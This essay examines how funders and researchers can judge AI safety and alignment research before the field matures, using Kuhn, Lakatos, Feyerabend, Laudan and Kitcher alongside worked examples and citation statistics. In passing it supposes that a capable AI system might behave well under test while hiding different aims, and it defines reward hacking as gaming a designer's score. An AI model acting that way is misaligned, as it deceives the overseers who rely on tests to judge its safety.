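# Recognising progress in AI safety research before the field has matured

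## What is the timing problem?

The timing problem is that funders, employers, journals and other researchers must judge AI safety research now, but the evidence that would show which work is good often arrives only after the field has matured. AI safety, which is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems, is a young field. Its researchers disagree about which problems to work on, which methods to trust and what would count as success, and much of their work concerns systems more capable than any that exist yet.

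A disagreement from late 2025 illustrates the problem. Neel Nanda leads the group at Google DeepMind that works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does by its internal computations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he announced that the group had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It would pick problems that bear directly on the safe arrival of very capable AI and measure its progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can score today and which stand in for what they really care about. Leo Gao defended the ambitious approach in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He still wants to understand fully how networks work, and he counts it as progress when researchers find simpler circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a given computation) that remain rigorously faithful to the network.

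Both men can point to progress by their own measure, but nobody knows which measure tracks the ultimate purpose of interpretability, which is to tell whether a very capable system is safe. Gao's circuits will look like groundwork if future systems turn out to have hidden aims that only a detailed account of their workings exposes, and like a long detour if checks that take less work catch the same aims. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both, describes the debate as open and argues that each side misses something. An assessor ranking the two programmes that winter had arguments to go on, but no result that both sides would have accepted as decisive.

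### Safety, alignment and agendas

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses "AI safety" for all efforts to prevent and mitigate harm from AI systems, including technical work, company procedures and government standards. AI alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Navaie defines alignment more strictly, requiring a system's objectives to stay acceptably compatible with human values even under adversarial and worst-case conditions.

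People also disagree about the field's outer boundary. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus on what makes a topic part of the field. They would include any project that aims to reduce harm from AI, including bias and privacy research. Some of the judging happens before anyone reads a paper because, as they note, the boundary affects which researchers the public and policymakers treat as experts.

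A research agenda is a stated set of problems and methods that a person or group pursues over several years. The standard early example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2016. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists the 2016 paper's five problems as negative side effects, reward hacking (a system gaming the score its designers set), scalable oversight (people supervising work they cannot check directly), safe exploration, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training.

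### Being an expert and being known as one

Anyone who judges research early also has to judge researchers, so it helps to know what an expert is. In *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, the philosopher Michel Croce defends a research-oriented account, in which a person is an expert in a domain if and only if they have "the capacity to contribute to the epistemic progress" of that domain. Experts contribute by giving true answers to the domain's disputed questions.

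Croce argues that this capacity requires both a better understanding of the domain than most people have and research abilities. The understanding is a grasp of how the domain's background assumptions, open questions and available answers connect. The abilities include creativity, perseverance, curiosity, thoroughness and self-scrutiny. To show that understanding alone is not enough, Croce borrows a case from the philosopher David Coady, in which a car accident leaves an outstanding scholar's memory intact but stops her from doing research or taking in new results. She still understands her subject better than almost anyone, but she can no longer advance it. Croce claims only that understanding and abilities together are "at least necessary" for the capacity, not that they guarantee it.

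On the rival view, which Croce finds in Coady and in Alvin Goldman's later work, an expert is someone who can help others, especially laypeople, solve problems they could not solve alone. Croce thinks this view counts the wrong people as experts. A grandmother with a vague idea of zoology can teach her grandson how fish breathe, but that doesn't make her an expert on fish. The view also has trouble accounting for the expertise of a chemist who makes real discoveries but is hopeless at explaining anything.

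The choice between the two definitions affects how soon an assessor can see results. Help to a layperson often has a visible effect fairly quickly, but a contribution to a field's progress may become visible only when the dispute it addresses has closed, which can take decades. The capacity to make the contribution exists the whole time, just as a glass is fragile even while it sits intact on a shelf. An alignment researcher could already have the ability to answer a disputed question without anyone, including the researcher, being able to tell.

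Croce touches on this difficulty in discussing definitions of expertise that rest on true beliefs. He notes that before the 1950s most scientists believed that cigarettes contained no harmful chemicals, and that nobody can judge from outside their own time who holds the most true beliefs. Goldman replies that difficulty in finding experts does not show that there are none, and Croce grants this for the sake of argument. That seems right, but it does not help a funder identify the experts.

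If experts are the ones who identify experts, Jamie Carlin Watson asks in *Expertise and Cognition*, how do they know that they are experts themselves? He also points out that Copernicus, Kepler and Newton look like experts if anyone does, yet physicists now think that a substantial portion of their beliefs were false.

Watson aims this at definitions that require a large stock of true beliefs, which Croce's account does not. But Croce's account does require true answers, and Newton's answer to the question of gravity was, strictly, false. To include Newton, one has to read "true" generously, as something like "close enough to the truth to advance physics". That reading is surely the sensible one, but it makes the assessor's job harder, because they must now tell which of today's imperfect theories will lead to better ones.

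In a mature field, an assessor can get around this by checking whether a researcher correctly answered questions that the field has since settled, and trusting their next answer accordingly. Alignment researchers have settled few questions, so assessors have little track record to check.

### What may still be unknown

"We don't know yet whether this work is any good" can mean several things. The work's answer may be false. It may be true but address a question that doesn't matter. Or the field may later abandon the terms of the question, so that "true" and "false" no longer quite apply.

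Claims in alignment research are unusually hard to verify. Navaie describes a safety claim as a claim of absence, meaning that its defender must show that a system will not do something, even under conditions that no test has covered. Researchers cannot test a system until it fails when the failure might be a catastrophe, and a capable system might behave well in a test only because it is hiding what it would do elsewhere.

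Independent checks would help, and Navaie looked for them in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. He coded the papers alone, and the 95% interval for the true share of papers citing such a check runs up to 27.8%. He concludes that independent verification cannot be common in the field. The method looks a little unfair, since a paper can rarely cite a replication of a result it is reporting for the first time. A search for later replications would be a better test. The pilot does suggest that readers of a new alignment paper usually have no independent check on its claims.

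Whether a question matters depends on how AI develops, and recent progress in alignment has left some researchers much less worried than they were. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He expects current strategies to be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment. Transformer holds that some of the biggest problems remain far from solved. If Garriga-Alonso is right, a researcher could spend these years correctly answering a speculative question and contribute very little, but if he is wrong, the same answer could be among the most useful work of the period.

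A field may also abandon the terms of a question before answering it. In the eighteenth century, chemists asked what became of the phlogiston that a metal gave off when it burned. The question was never answered, because Lavoisier's successors stopped believing in phlogiston. Something similar could happen to the question "how can we align an AI system with human values?" *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that this question is fundamentally underspecified. There may be no fixed target to align with, partly because AI systems can change the preferences by which people evaluate them. The paper recommends investing now in mitigating harm and making institutions more resilient. If the field came to accept this argument, much careful work on aligning AI with human values would never be judged right or wrong. Later researchers would stop reading it, except perhaps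 for parts they could use for something else.

### Fields without a paradigm

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, gave the best-known account of fields in this condition in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm here means the shared set of problems, methods and model solutions by which a field judges its work. Once a field has one, most of its members do what Kuhn called normal science, solving puzzles that arise within the paradigm and broadly agreeing on what a solution looks like. In the preparadigmatic stage before that, rival schools each start from their own foundations and share no standard for settling their differences.

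Kuhn's main illustration is the study of electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century. One group of experimenters treated attraction and the generation of charge by friction as the basic phenomena. They explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound and put off the study of conduction. Another group treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic, and did no better with conduction. A third group started from conduction, thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through bodies, and had trouble explaining some attractions and repulsions. Each school was good at explaining the phenomena it treated as basic. Benjamin Franklin and his immediate successors then produced a theory that explained nearly all of the phenomena about equally well, and it mostly replaced the separate schools.

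Early fact-gathering tends to be haphazard because, without a paradigm, almost any fact might be relevant. Daniel Tan (2024), in *Mech interp lacks good paradigms*, applied this to interpretability with a thought experiment from neuroscience. Suppose researchers studied a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely, as neuroscientists study a brain, by disabling one part after another to see what stops working. The results would not reveal how the chip is organised. Such techniques are common in interpretability, and Tan worries that researchers may lack the concepts to make sense of what they find.

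Kuhn's view is that schools without shared standards still make progress, each by its own standards. Members of a school can see what they have added to the subject as they understand it, but nobody has a way to compare one school's progress with another's. Nanda and Gao are in nearly the same position, with one side solving proxy tasks and the other explaining circuits.

Kuhn also thought that scientists in mature fields misremember this stage. Their textbooks present the past as a straight line to the present paradigm, keeping the parts of older work that fit and implying that earlier scientists were working on today's problems. Scientists also misremember their own careers this way. John Dalton's recollections made it seem that he had been interested from early on in the proportions in which chemical elements combine. According to Kuhn, Dalton came to chemistry with questions from physics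 and meteorology, and the problem of proportions occurred to him only together with its solution. So by the time late evidence arrives, whichever school won has usually already filtered it. Kuhn mostly left it to others, notably Imre Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend, to ask whether anyone inside the early stage can still judge a line of research sensibly.

### Is alignment preparadigmatic?

Many alignment researchers say that their field has not yet matured. Adam Shimi argued this in 2021 by contrasting it with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much computation they need. A reader of a complexity paper does not need to know who wrote it, because the result is usually one of a few types, such as an algorithm, a lower bound on the work a problem requires, or a proof that a problem is among the hardest in its class. Ordinary training teaches the reader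 how much each type matters. Shimi observed that a reader of new alignment research looks at the author's name and a few keywords and guesses which school it comes from.

He attributed this to the problem itself. "Make AIs well-behaved" contains two terms that nobody has clearly defined. Some researchers study what kind of AI systems people will build, others study what good behaviour would consist of, and others propose solutions that assume answers to both questions without stating them. Shimi did not want the field to solve this by rushing to choose a paradigm. A paradigm built around a deep abstraction such as agency might take decades to help with the practical problem. One that fixed the definitions now would devalue research into whether they were right.

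The Dovetail research group gives a milder diagnosis in *Pre-paradigmatic*. Dovetail works on agent foundations, the attempt to describe precisely what agents are and how they pursue goals. The group says there is general agreement about a cluster of phenomena and problems, but none about the concepts, theories and methods for dealing with them.

Navaie's ten papers offer a small piece of evidence about whether the field has shared standards. All three papers on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) reported worst-case or adversarial results, as did the single paper on robustness. None of the four papers on training from human feedback or the two on interpretability did. This is partly because red-teaming papers are about attacking models. Still, it is hard to call this kind of reporting a standard of the field when every paper in some areas does it and no paper in others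 does.

The clearest dissent, which covers only interpretability, is Lee Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (June 2025). Sharkey argues that interpretability was never preparadigmatic because it inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism (the older tradition of modelling the mind with networks of simple units). It took from them the idea that a network spreads its representations over many neurons. It also took the method of finding out what a neuron does by looking for the inputs that excite it most, which Hubel and Wiesel used on living brains in 1959. The standard for a publishable finding carried over too. Neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in 2005, and interpretability researchers reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in an artificial network in 2021.

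Sharkey concedes that interpretability could validly count as preparadigmatic if its parent field is taken to be machine learning. A more serious difficulty is that his own definition of a paradigm includes standards for what makes a legitimate contribution, and half a year after his post, Nanda and Gao were disagreeing about exactly that. Sharkey could reply that the subfield had entered what Kuhn called a crisis, the phase in which unsolved anomalies pile up and researchers start to question fundamentals, since he thinks this too. But someone judging work as it appears is in much the same position whether the field is in crisis or has yet to form its first paradigm.

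Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) describes alignment as a whole in terms that fit poorly with the label "pre-paradigmatic", though it does not argue against the label directly. Ngo writes of "a partial paradigm shift" that began around the founding of OpenAI, when researchers took up a more empirical approach on the assumption that very capable AI would come from existing methods without new insight into intelligence. He also refers to the "current failed paradigm". Both phrases imply that the field has had a paradigm. But Ngo uses the word loosely, for a set of people and the kinds of argument they accept when they justify a project, whereas Kuhn's sense of the word requires model solutions.

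Kuhn's scheme may also not fit alignment very well under any label, because he wrote mostly about sciences that try to explain nature. Alignment aims to produce AI systems that do what people intend, and such systems could work before their makers agree on a theory of them. Engineers built useful steam engines well before anyone had thermodynamics. Alignment could therefore succeed without ever converging on a paradigm, and an assessor who waited for convergence might wait indefinitely. Unlike the steam engineers, however, alignment researchers cannot yet run the systems that matter most to them, because those systems do not exist.

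## Can a line of research be judged before its outcome is known?

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought that people could judge how rival lines of research were doing while they were still competing. He explained how in an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970). Kuhn had described how scientists come to change their minds, and Lakatos wanted a standard for judging whether they had good reasons to.

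### Lakatos's test

Lakatos was trying to improve on Karl Popper, who held that scientists make progress by proposing theories that observation could refute and then trying hard to refute them. But nobody can test a theory entirely on its own, so when a prediction fails, a resourceful theorist can always blame something other than the theory. In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos imagines someone who believes that a thread breaks when its load exceeds its strength, takes the strength of a particular thread to be one pound, and hangs a two-pound iron weight on it. The thread holds. The theory may be false, but it is also possible that a hidden magnet in the ceiling was pulling the weight up, that damp had strengthened the thread, or that the scales were wrong.

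Some of these excuses are better than others. If damp strengthened the thread, other damp threads should also hold more than expected, which anyone can test. If the theorist instead says that the thread was a "superthread", and that superthreads never break, this saves the theory but gives no one anything new to look for. Lakatos thought scientists may protect a theory as much as they like, provided they learn something new by doing so.

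He therefore judged a whole series of theories together and called the series a research programme. A programme has a hard core of claims that its members have decided not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. In Newton's programme, the laws of motion and gravitation were the hard core, and assumptions about the number and shape of the planets were part of the belt.

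The members also have a plan for developing the belt. Newton began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed, point-like sun. This model violated his own third law, so he let both bodies move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, replaced the points with balls, set the balls spinning and let the planets attract one another. He made most of these changes because the earlier models were obviously too simple, not because observations contradicted them. Lakatos inferred that Newton would have learned very little from a refutation of one of the early models.

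A programme is progressive if each change to its belt predicts a novel fact, meaning something improbable or even impossible given what people knew before, and if observation has confirmed at least some of these predictions. Otherwise it is degenerating, and its members are typically explaining what a rival or a lucky experimenter has already found.

Niels Bohr's programme on the structure of the atom went through both phases. Its hard core included the claims that electrons keep to certain orbits and that an atom emits light when an electron jumps between them. Bohr predicted that a spectral line others had attributed to hydrogen would appear in tubes containing no hydrogen, and it did. By the mid-1920s the programme was in trouble. When Bohr's formula for the spectra of two-atom molecules failed, his followers changed the term *m*² in it to *m*(*m* + 1). The new formula fitted the data,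 but they had no other reason to choose it. Wave mechanics soon replaced the programme, explaining its earlier successes and leading to new discoveries.

Lakatos thought that a run of failures was not an objective reason to eliminate a programme unless it also faced a rival of this kind.

Lakatos's collaborator Elie Zahar later persuaded him to loosen the definition of novelty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), the problem was a slow shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades before Einstein explained it. Under the original definition, Einstein deserved no credit for the explanation, which seems absurd. Zahar proposed that a known fact can also count as novel if nobody designed the programme's hard core to explain it. This version is much easier to apply to AI alignment, where researchers often test methods on behaviour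 they already know about. They get credit if a method explains behaviour they did not design it to explain, but not if they adjusted it until it gave the right answer.

### Prout and the wisdom of hindsight

Lakatos's case of William Prout shows how long it can take to judge a line of research. In an anonymous paper of 1815, Prout, an Edinburgh physician, claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, based on the idea that all atoms are made of hydrogen atoms. But chemists kept finding that a chlorine atom weighed about 35.5 times as much as a hydrogen atom.

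As Lakatos tells the story, Prout's supporters blamed impure samples for the exceptions to his theory and set out to improve the methods of purification. They had some success, but some exceptions remained. In 1860 the Belgian chemist Jean Stas, who had made very careful measurements, concluded that Prout's theory was "without foundations". Jean Charles de Marignac answered that Stas's experiments were perfectly exact but that imperfect methods might still explain the differences. So the two men disagreed about what further work would show, even though they agreed that the measurements were good.

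In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were only averages. He was very close to the truth, but the theories he built on this idea failed and led to no new facts. Ernest Rutherford's school found the explanation a generation later. Chemists had assumed that they could separate any two pure elements by chemical means, but Frederick Soddy and others found that atoms of different weights can behave identically in chemical reactions. We now call such atoms isotopes. About three quarters of the chlorine atoms on Earth have a weight close to 35 and the rest a weight close to 37, so the average is about 0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 37 = 35.5. Soddy later compared the nineteenth-century measurements of atomic weight to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty.

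Lakatos concluded that nobody had ever had a rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme. A critic might give the case less weight than he did. Lakatos himself admitted that he had tidied up the history. The real Prout denied that there were any exceptions and insisted that chlorine weighed exactly 36. Later physics also vindicated Prout only in part, since nuclei contain neutrons as well as protons and their weights are only close to whole numbers. And one recovery is weak evidence about how often programmes in this condition recover.

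The case better illustrates why assessors found it so hard to judge the programme at the time. The discovery of isotopes, which rescued the programme, was a by-product of research on a different subject. An assessor in 1860 who knew everything about the programme, including the talents of everyone working on it, would still have had no way to foresee that discovery.

Lakatos found the same delay in cases where the evidence already existed. In 1881 Albert Michelson tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium thought to carry light waves. He thought that his failure to detect it confirmed one theory of the ether against another. Hendrik Lorentz then found a mistake in his calculations, but Michelson told Lord Rayleigh in 1887 that he had never published a correction because the work had attracted so little attention. He and Edward Morley repeated the experiment that year,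 and physicists kept trying to explain the result with new versions of the ether theory. The result came to look like decisive evidence against the ether only about twenty-five years later, when Einstein's programme had explained it and predicted many other things.

Even novelty can take time to recognise. The kinetic theory of heat, which treats heat as the motion of tiny particles, lagged behind its rival for decades and seemed to be only a speculative description of known facts. After the work on Brownian motion in 1905, those descriptions turned out to be discoveries about atoms. Lakatos wrote that "one can be 'wise' only after the event", and he concluded from this history that a promising young programme should be sheltered for a while from an established rival, even if it has not yet overtaken that rival anywhere.

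### Feyerabend's objection

Feyerabend replied, in his own contribution to the 1970 volume, that a standard of this kind has practical force only if it comes with a time limit. If a degenerating programme can recover, its members can always claim that it is about to. "If you are permitted to wait," he asked, "why not wait a little longer?" Kuhn, whom Lakatos quotes, similarly complained that Lakatos had told people nothing at all unless he could supply criteria they could use at the time.

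The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Feyerabend's objection to Lakatos as a dilemma. If scientists must abandon degenerating programmes and funders must stop paying for them, they will end some programmes that would have recovered, including some of the best science. If nobody has to act on the judgement that a programme is degenerating, it is hard to say how Lakatos's position differs from Feyerabend's own, often summed up as "anything goes". Feyerabend dedicated *Against Method* (1975) to Lakatos as a "friend and fellow-anarchist".

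Lakatos answered that his critics had confused appraising a programme with advising people what to do about it. He held that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, and even afterwards, as long as they admit that its public record is poor and don't deceive themselves about the risk.

This answers the objection that the standard is empty. A score can be useful even without instructions on how to act on it, and others can rightly criticise someone who hides a bad one. If an alignment researcher's agenda has been used for five years to explain other people's findings, the researcher can decide to continue with it, but ought to tell a prospective student about that record.

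The answer is much less satisfactory for a funder. To know how risky it is to back a degenerating programme, a funder needs some idea of how likely it is to recover, and Lakatos's score only records what has happened so far. Lakatos recognised this gap and wrote that his method needed an additional principle of induction to connect accepting and rejecting programmes with getting closer to the truth. Without something like that, a scientist can honestly admit to taking a risk and have no idea whether it is one in two or one in a thousand.

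Lakatos also did not keep to his distinction. In the same reply he said that journal editors should refuse to publish people who stick to degenerating programmes, and that research foundations should refuse to fund them. This advice brings back the first half of the dilemma. If nineteenth-century funders had followed it, Prout's supporters might have had to stop before their programme recovered. According to the encyclopedia, Lakatos's surviving letters contain no developed answer to Feyerabend, and the problem is still open. The reply is therefore a successful defence of honest record-keeping, but it does not settle when to stop.

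### Working on an idea without believing it

Part of the trouble is that Lakatos, in a footnote to his 1970 essay, defined rejecting a programme as deciding to stop working on it. Other philosophers distinguish accepting an idea, which means judging it true or successful, from pursuing it, which means judging it worth working on. On this view, Stas could have been right in 1860 that chemists should not accept Prout's theory, and Marignac could have been right that some of them should keep working on it.

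A line of research can be worth pursuing even if it will probably fail. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two research agendas. Agenda X has a 60% chance of producing a gain of 10, in whatever units the funder cares about, and agenda Y has a 10% chance of producing a gain of 100. Either agenda produces nothing if it fails. The expected value of X is 0.6 × 10 = 6, and that of Y is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so a funder who wants the largest expected gain should pursue Y, despite its 90% chance of failure.

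The funder who backs Y will look wrong nine times in ten. If someone else backs X and the two outcomes are independent, X succeeds and Y fails 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.9), both fail 36% of the time, and Y succeeds only 10% of the time. Anyone who judges the two funders by results will therefore prefer the one who chose X more than five times as often as the one who chose Y, even though Y was the better choice.

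If Y's chance of success is only 5%, its expected value is 5, and X is better. The two are equal at 6%. Few people could tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance for a research agenda with no track record, so a funder may be confident that Y is unlikely to succeed but quite unsure whether it is a better choice than X.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who measured gravity for the United States Coast Survey, saw that these decisions were partly economic. His 1879 "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research" dealt with how to divide a fixed budget between investigations. His rule was to spend each additional dollar where it would bring the most valuable reduction in error, until another dollar would do equal good in any of them. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so it takes four observations to halve the error of one, and sixteen to halve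 it again. A dollar therefore tends to do more good in a new investigation than in an old one, once its setup has been paid for.

Peirce later applied the same thinking to hypotheses, and argued that scientists should give priority to a hypothesis that is cheap to test even if it is not very likely. The example shows why. Suppose that, before funding X or Y, the funder could buy a test that shows for certain whether Y will work. One time in ten, the funder would gain 100 from Y. The other nine times, the funder would switch to X, with its expected gain of 6. The expected gain with the test is 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 15.4, compared with 10 without it, so the test is worth paying up to 5.4 for. A similar test of X would be worth nothing, because even a guaranteed gain of 10 from X is no better than the expected gain from Y.

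Real research rarely includes a test as decisive as that, and someone still has to say where the probabilities come from. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan proposed that assessors look at how fast a line of research is improving. He measured the success of a research tradition by the problems it had solved, weighted by importance, minus the difficulties it had run into. He argued that scientists should accept the tradition with the best total but may rationally pursue the one with the fastest recent progress, even if its total is much worse. He used this distinction to explain the early interest in Dalton's atomic theory, which at first had solved fewer problems than the established chemistry.

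Suppose an old tradition has solved 100 problems and solves 2 more a year, while a new one has solved 20 and solves 8 more a year. According to Laudan, scientists should accept the old tradition for now but may work on the new one. If these rates hold, the new tradition will catch up in a little over 13 years (80 ÷ 6).

The weakness of Laudan's criterion is that early rates of progress may not last. Researchers starting a new line of work often solve the easy problems first, so fast early progress may reflect how many easy problems there were. Laurie Anne Whitt, who worked on the same question in the early 1990s, doubted that the criterion was enough to make a theory worth pursuing. An agenda that has just begun also has no rate of progress, although Laudan could reply that he was offering one good reason for pursuit, not the only one.

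Ernan McMullin, an Irish philosopher and priest, put more weight on what he called fertility, the capacity of a theory to suggest its own improvements. He separated the fertility a theory has already shown from the fertility people only hope it has. Bohr's model of the atom, for example, started with circular orbits, and Arnold Sommerfeld extended it to elliptical ones. When Sommerfeld also corrected for the high speed of the electrons, as Einstein's mechanics required, he could account for fine details of the hydrogen spectrum that Bohr's first model had missed. He had got the idea of where to look from the model itself. This kind of evidence is available sooner than a confirmed prediction, but scientists can see possible improvements in almost any theory they favour, and it is hard for them to tell real fertility from their own enthusiasm.

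### Are there general criteria?

More recent work proposes criteria for whether an idea is worth pursuing before it has much of a record. In *Epistemic justification in the context of pursuit*, Šešelja and Straßer (2014) adapt three standards for young theories from Laurence BonJour's coherence theory, on which beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. The standards are consistency, explanatory power and inferential density, which is roughly how many inferences connect the theory's parts. They also require the theory to have a programmatic character, so that scientists can see how to develop it further. A theory that does well on these counts has what they call potential coherence, which means that it shows promise of becoming a candidate for acceptance, even if it isn't coherent yet.

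Šešelja and Erik Weber applied these criteria to Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, which he proposed in 1912 and most geologists did not accept until the 1960s. Wegener could explain why coastlines, fossils and rock formations match across oceans, but he had no convincing account of what moves continents. Šešelja and Weber concluded that it was irrational to dismiss the theory as unworthy of pursuit, whether or not geologists had grounds to accept it. The criteria work well here, but Šešelja and Weber already knew that the theory had turned out to be largely right. A harder test would be to ask assessors to apply the criteria to a mix of current theories, then wait to see which hold up.

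Will Fleisher describes "inquisitive reasons" for working on a theory, which are reasons to think that the work will help inquiry along, even if they are not evidence that the theory is true. For example, ease of testing can be a reason to work on a theory, but it does not make the theory more likely to be true. Fleisher also argues that scientists can rationally commit themselves to a theory and defend it in public without believing it. If he is right, a researcher's strong public advocacy of an agenda is poor evidence that the researcher thinks it will work.

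Jamie Shaw doubts that there are any general criteria for deciding what is worth pursuing. In "On the Very Idea of Pursuitworthiness" (2022), he draws on Feyerabend's argument that scientists have often revived ideas that earlier generations had good reason to dismiss. If so, any criterion that rules out some ideas risks ruling out one that would have proved fruitful.

The argument is strongest against permanent bans. It is weaker against a funder who has to choose ten proposals out of a hundred this year, because applicants can resubmit rejected proposals next year, and picking at random would be foolish if some proposals are more promising. But the criteria are worth using only if they work better than chance, and the philosophers who propose them have mostly supported them with historical cases whose outcomes they already knew.

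Whether a line of research is worth pursuing also depends on who is deciding. In *The rationality of scientific reasoning in the context of pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer offer a general pattern in which pursuing something is rational for a given person or group exactly when it serves a given set of goals. A doctoral student who needs results in three years and a foundation with a thirty-year horizon can therefore agree about an agenda's chances and rationally reach opposite decisions about pursuing it.

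### Why a community should spread its bets

The right line of research for one person also depends on what others are working on. Philip Kitcher showed this in "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990), using models in which scientists choose between rival methods for one problem. In these models, each extra person adds less to a method's chance of success, so at some point the next person is more useful on a method that is less likely to work.

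Suppose ten researchers want to solve the same problem and can use either a leading method or a weaker rival, and the two methods succeed or fail independently. The figures in this table are invented but follow Kitcher's reasoning.

| Researchers on the leading method | Researchers on the rival | Chance the leading method succeeds | Chance the rival succeeds | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
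| 10 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 60.0% |
| 9 | 1 | 59% | 9% | 62.7% |
| 8 | 2 | 58% | 15% | 64.3% |
| 7 | 3 | 56% | 18% | 63.9% |

The community is most likely to find a solution when eight researchers work on the leading method and two on its rival. The chance that both methods fail is then 0.42 × 0.85, or 35.7%, which leaves a 64.3% chance of a solution. If each researcher instead picks the method most likely to work, all ten will choose the leading one, and the chance of a solution will be only 60%.

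Kitcher suggested that less noble motives, such as wanting credit, can help. Suppose that those who worked on a successful method share the credit equally. With everyone on the leading method, each can expect 60% ÷ 10 = 6% of the credit for a solution. Someone who moves to the rival alone can expect 9%. A second person who moves can expect 15% ÷ 2 = 7.5%, which is better than the 6.6% from staying. A third would get only 6%, against 7.25% for staying, so only two move. (This ignores how to divide the credit when both methods succeed.) Researchers who want credit thus arrive at the split that is best for the community, although with other numbers they might only get close.

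Scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, which seems harsh on someone who makes the same discovery a week later. In "The Role of the Priority Rule in Science" (2003), Michael Strevens argued that this makes sense because a second discovery adds little for society, and because rewarding only the winner encourages scientists to divide themselves usefully among research programmes.

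These models give a partial answer to Feyerabend. Alan Musgrave, who edited the 1970 volume with Lakatos, suggested in 1976 that Lakatos's standard could advise the community instead of individuals, so that most researchers should work on progressive programmes while a few may stay with degenerating ones. Kitcher's reasoning shows why those few might be doing useful work, not just work that the rest should tolerate. In the 8–2 split, the two people on the rival method are right to work on it even though they fail 85% of the time.

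The models assume that somebody has a rough idea of each method's chances and that the methods won't all fail for the same reason. If two alignment agendas both assume that future AI systems will resemble current ones, funding both gives less protection than the table suggests. The researchers in Kitcher's model can recognise a solution when they have one, whereas alignment researchers may disagree about whether a method has made a system safe. If a few funders choose most of the projects in a field, they have to spread the work across methods deliberately, because individual researchers looking for credit can't do it for them.

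The argument justifies only some unpopular agendas. It supports the second person on the rival method but not the third, whose move lowers the community's chance of success from 64.3% to 63.9%. A researcher who uses it to defend an unpopular agenda therefore has to argue that the agenda has some real chance of working, could succeed where the popular ones fail, and has too few people working on it.

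## How often do scientists recognise important work when it appears?

Arguing that an unpopular agenda has a real chance of success requires estimating that chance before the agenda has produced much. Researchers have measured how well scientists make similar judgements in established fields, usually by comparing early verdicts on work with its later citations. In most of these studies the judges do better than random guessing and are fairly good at spotting weak work, but they have much more trouble predicting which good work will matter most.

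### Delayed recognition

Some papers attract almost no citations for years and then a great many. Anthony van Raan, who studies citation statistics, named them "Sleeping Beauties" in 2004. Early searches for them used fixed thresholds for the length of the sleep and the number of later citations, so the number found depended on the thresholds. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) introduced the beauty coefficient, a score that anyone can compute for any paper.

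Imagine a graph of a paper's yearly citations, with a straight line running from the year of publication to the year in which the paper received the most. The coefficient measures how far the paper stayed below that line on the way up. If $c_t$ is the number of citations in year $t$ after publication and $p$ is the peak year, the height of the line in year $t$ is $h_t = c_0 + (c_p - c_0)\,t/p$, and the coefficient is

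$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{p} \frac{h_t - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)}$$

The top of the fraction is the gap between the line and the actual citations in year $t$. Dividing by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none) makes early citations lower the score. Here is the calculation for an invented paper that peaks with 10 citations in its fifth year.

| Year | Citations | Height of the line | Gap | Divided by | Contribution |
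|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 14. A paper whose citations peaked in the year it came out would score 0. If a paper has no citations until it peaks with *n* citations in year *T*, the formula reduces to *n*(*T* − 1)/2, so a peak of 10 citations after fifty years without any gives a score of 245.

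Ke and colleagues computed the coefficient for about 22.4 million papers from more than a century of natural and social science. They found a continuous range of scores, with no natural gap between Sleeping Beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that the phenomenon is far from exceptional. That conclusion depends on how high a score a paper needs to count as a Sleeping Beauty. The top 1% of papers scored about 33 or more. A paper with no citations in its first eight years and ten in the ninth would score 35, and few people would call that serious neglect. To reach the top 1,000, about one paper in 22,000, the same paper would need at least 91 citations in its ninth year.

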